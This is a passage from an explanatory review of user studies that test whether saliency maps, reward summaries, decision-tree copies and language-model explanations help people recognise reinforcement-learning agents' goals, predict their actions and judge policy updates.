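One goal raised the average for expected rewards to 34.9%. Participants were right 50.5% of the time about the agent that was trying to lose a life, and about 30% of the time on average for the other three. Only the agent trying to lose a life expected negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus sign alone. For the other goals, they had to work out which behaviour would produce a given pattern of positive rewards.

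Even the minus sign helped less than it should have. Someone who always noticed it, and guessed among the other three goals when it was absent, would have been right 50% of the time. Participants scored well below that, so many of them evidently missed or misunderstood the sign.

The description of the next action also did well on only one goal, survival, with 46.5% of answers correct. Across all agents, participants chose survival in 36% of their answers, so they would often have been right about the surviving agent by chance, which probably explains much of the result. Towers and colleagues suggest that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots than that it is trying to die.

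With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. In 37 of 100 answers about the agent trying to lose a life, people said it was eating dots. Towers and colleagues explain that a map can be useful only if the features people consider important for a goal are the ones the network relies on. If a highlighted dot means "food" to viewers but plays some other part in the network's calculation, many of them will make the same mistake. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak, because random guessing would also make the most popular answer wrong for all four goals about a third of the time.

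### Feeling sure and being right

Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only for the video. People were confident in nearly half of their answers about saliency maps, but those answers were no more accurate than guesses. For the description of the next action, people marked few answers "very confident", and only 20.8% of those were right.

Ratings of understanding were no more reliable. People rated the next-action description almost as highly as the video (3.50 against 3.56), although they answered correctly about half as often with it. They may well have understood the description, but it was of little use for working out the agent's goal. The summary of expected rewards received the lowest rating for understanding but produced the second-highest accuracy.

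Some weaknesses in the study might have lowered the scores. Several participants said they found the task or the explanations confusing, and the survey didn't check whether people were still paying attention. The median participant spent only 14 minutes on all 16 questions, so the results don't show what a developer could learn from the same explanations over several days. The agents also sometimes played badly, which would make any goal harder to recognise.

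### Early studies of the next move

In earlier studies, researchers mostly asked people to predict the agent's next action. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports a test in which 40 people watched clips of an agent playing Pacman, each ending just before an important move. Half then saw ordinary screenshots, and the other half saw maps shaded to show which objects raised or lowered the agent's estimate of its future reward. The two groups predicted the move about equally well, with 56.5% correct for screenshots and 58.0% for maps.

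The results varied widely between clips. In one, the agent could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some dots. Of the people who saw screenshots, 75% predicted that it would go for the cherry, as a human player might. The agent went down, as 60% of those who saw the maps had predicted. In another clip, the screenshot group did better. Maps may therefore help when an agent's priorities differ from a person's and hinder when they don't, but a user wouldn't know in advance which was the case.

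Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, assessed how well people could describe an agent separately from how well they could predict its actions. In the study, 124 students with no training in AI watched an agent play a simple war game, in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. One group saw saliency maps, and another saw bars that split each Q-value into types of reward, such as damage to enemies and damage to friends. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Participants predicted each attack before seeing the agent's choice and any explanation for it, so an explanation could help them predict only later decisions.

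When participants described at the end how the agent made decisions, those who had seen both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither. Eight people noticed a flaw in what the agent had learned: it gave too much weight to avoiding harm to its own side. All eight had seen the reward bars. But no group got better at predicting the agent's choices during the session. When the agent made a choice that people found counter-intuitive, such as attacking an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, no group did better than random guessing.

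More information sometimes made people's predictions worse. At three of the decision points, the group that saw both explanations made the least accurate predictions and the group that saw neither made the most accurate ones. At one of these points, people without explanations reasoned correctly that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health, while some people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time more often, 17 times compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

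### Explanations built on a simpler copy

Recent methods often train a decision tree to copy the agent. The tree picks each action through a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) give a language model the tests that led to the current action and ask it to explain that action. In their search-and-rescue game, an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. If the tests check only for unexplored rooms, the language model can infer that the engineer is exploring and will ignore any rubble in view.

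In one study, 29 people predicted the agent's next action, saw an explanation, and then predicted it again. The explanations came from the new method, a language model that had seen only examples of the agent's behaviour, a fixed template that put the tree's tests into words, or a human expert.

The new explanations multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about 4 compared with no explanation. Someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right about 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between these explanations and the expert's.

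The new explanations multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by 14 compared with explanations based on examples of behaviour, and by 18 compared with the template. Both ratios are much larger than the ratio for no explanation, so a poor explanation may be worse than none. If the ratios can be combined, the same person would be right only about 22% of the time with an explanation based on examples and 18% with the template.

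Participants didn't prefer the explanations that helped them most. They rated the new explanations and those based on examples about equally, despite the large difference in accuracy. They preferred the expert's explanations to the new ones, although the two worked about equally well. In interviews, some people said they noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but liked it anyway, because it could have been true of a different agent. Participants also couldn't reliably spot false statements in the explanations.

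This is the clearest evidence here that an explanation can improve people's predictions of an agent's next action. However, the researchers wrote the agents' rules by hand to know the true reasons for each action. A policy learned by a neural network may be much harder for a decision tree to copy.

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) copied trained networks, including one that plays Ms. Pacman. The copy, a decision tree, scored almost exactly as well as the original. They then showed 50 people the tree and four game states, and asked which action the *tree* would choose. The tree's tests use 16 numbers with no known meaning, which a neural network extracts from the screen. One question listed "Feature 2 = 6909.615".

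A person can answer such a question by comparing numbers, without knowing whether a ghost is nearby. The test therefore measures whether people can follow the tree, which is useful for checking a decision afterwards. It doesn't measure whether they could foresee the agent's next move while watching the game, where they couldn't see Feature 2.

Other studies test whether people can predict steps larger than a single action. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants answered questions about which tasks a team of agents could carry out next. They did better when explanations showed how the agents' tasks depended on one another and which steps were certain or uncertain than when explanations covered each agent separately. These tasks are close to sub-goals, and a person can check whether they happen.

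### People predict other people better

*Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) compared how well people predict the performance of an agent and of another person at the same task. The 119 participants first tried 30 times to land a simulated spacecraft between two flags, and succeeded in about one attempt in ten. They then watched the first half to three quarters of each of 40 recorded landing attempts, half by a trained agent and half by a human operator, and guessed without any explanations whether each would succeed. The researchers had chosen the recordings so that the agent and the human succeeded equally often.

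Participants were right about 58% of the time for the agent and 67% for the human. Telling them who was flying made no significant difference, so the gap seems to come from how the two flew. The human steadied the craft above the landing pad and then came down. The agent tended to land outside the flags and then slide along the ground until it was between them, which could easily look like a failure until the last moment.

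People's predictions about the agent were slightly less accurate than answering "success" every time would have been, because 60% of the landings succeeded. The participants didn't know this success rate, but anyone supervising a real agent could look up its record and might learn more from that than from watching it.

The participants didn't notice the gap and believed they had predicted the agent and the human about equally well. Those who were better at landing the craft themselves were more confident in their predictions, but no more accurate. An expert at a task may therefore not be good at supervising an agent that does it differently. The experiment tested only one agent and one game, so the size of the gap may differ in other settings.

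### Judging whether an update helped

People also need to foresee how an agent will behave after its developers change it. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked 280 people to correct an agent's moves in a grid game with coloured balls to collect and lava to avoid. After each round, the system proposed whichever of its ready-made policies best matched the corrections. Most participants then saw the old and new policies side by side and chose one.

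One group saw both policies on the board they had just corrected, and another saw them on the board where the policies' scores differed most. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen policy had the better average score across 18 boards. When the update had made the agent worse, people who saw the board with the largest score difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, against 42.0% for those who saw the corrected board again. Those who saw the corrected board again accepted most of the harmful updates, even though the researchers had told everyone that updates could do harm.

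The familiar board was misleading because the new policy could fix the mistakes a person had pointed out on it and still do worse elsewhere. Participants were still almost equally satisfied with the two displays overall, and they rated the familiar board higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent.

To find the most revealing board, the system had to score both policies with the correct reward function. A real system that uses feedback because nobody can write down the correct reward function can't do this. It could instead show situations where the two policies act most differently, though some of those differences might not matter to the user.

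### Why a prediction fails

An explanation can fail to improve predictions for three reasons. It may describe the agent inaccurately, people may misunderstand it, or they may understand it but it may not address what they were asked to predict. A study that records only the share of correct predictions can't distinguish these reasons, although each needs a different remedy. The table shows three checks that could distinguish them.

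| Check | Untrue | Misread | Understood but unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent respond as the explanation implies when researchers change the game? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can people say correctly what the explanation shows? | Either | No | Yes |
| Could a reader who made no mistakes predict the agent from it? | Not reliably | Yes | No |

The first check, which Atrey and colleagues used when they moved the tunnel in Breakout, needs no participants. They point out that saliency methods alter pixels directly and can produce images the game never would, whereas changing the game itself produces situations the agent could encounter.

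Researchers can test a decision tree that copies an agent by counting how often the two choose the same action, but high agreement may not be enough to predict the agent's behavior. In a spacecraft-landing game, Qian and colleagues found that a tree agreed with one agent in 78% of states but earned less than half of the agent's reward. If the tree's errors were independent, it would predict five actions in a row correctly only about 29% of the time.

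Accurate predictions don't prove that an explanation is true. Zhang and colleagues accept that their decision tree may not represent how an agent really decides, but argue that a rough account can still be useful. It may be enough for someone who only needs to know where a robot will go next, but a developer who relies on it to fix a problem could change the wrong thing.

Researchers can detect misreading by asking people what an explanation shows before asking what the agent will do. Towers and colleagues asked one comprehension question about each kind of explanation, but didn't check how participants read the individual examples. Participants probably misread the summary of expected rewards, because many of them didn't use the minus sign it included. Researchers can also present the same content in two forms. Zhang and colleagues came close to doing this, since their template and new explanations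 were both based on the decision tree's tests. People did far better with the new explanations, although the language model may also have drawn conclusions that the template left to the reader.

The description of the next action is the most likely example of an explanation that people understood but couldn't use. "The agent moves left" is easy to understand, but it fits all four goals, so it doesn't show which one the agent is pursuing. People given the same sentence would score perfectly on a next-action test, so whether an explanation helps depends on what they are asked. The saliency maps are harder to classify because Towers and colleagues think people misread them but didn't test whether the maps correctly showed what the agents relied on.

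Researchers can measure how much an explanation helps by asking people to predict an agent's behavior before and after seeing it, as long as another group predicts twice without an explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses this before-and-after design to test language models' explanations of themselves, with both people and language models making the predictions. A third group could see an explanation taken from a different agent. If that group predicts just as well, the improvement doesn't come from the explanation's content.

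If developers change the agent as well as the explanation, the agent's predictability without an explanation may also change. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a language model to act more consistently with rules that it had stated. Even when the predictor never saw the rules, the accuracy of its predictions of the model's behaviour rose from 73.0% to 78.5%. Comparing the old model without an explanation to the new model with one would wrongly credit this gain to the explanation. The same problem could arise with the agents that Towers and colleagues retrained to predict their rewards step by step.

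A program could stand in for the reader who makes no mistakes, and researchers increasingly use language models in this role because studies with people are slow and expensive. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can make its prediction without using the explanation. In a familiar game such as Ms. Pacman, it may rely instead on what it has already learned about sensible play. Giving it an explanation that contradicts the obvious move would show whether it uses the explanation.
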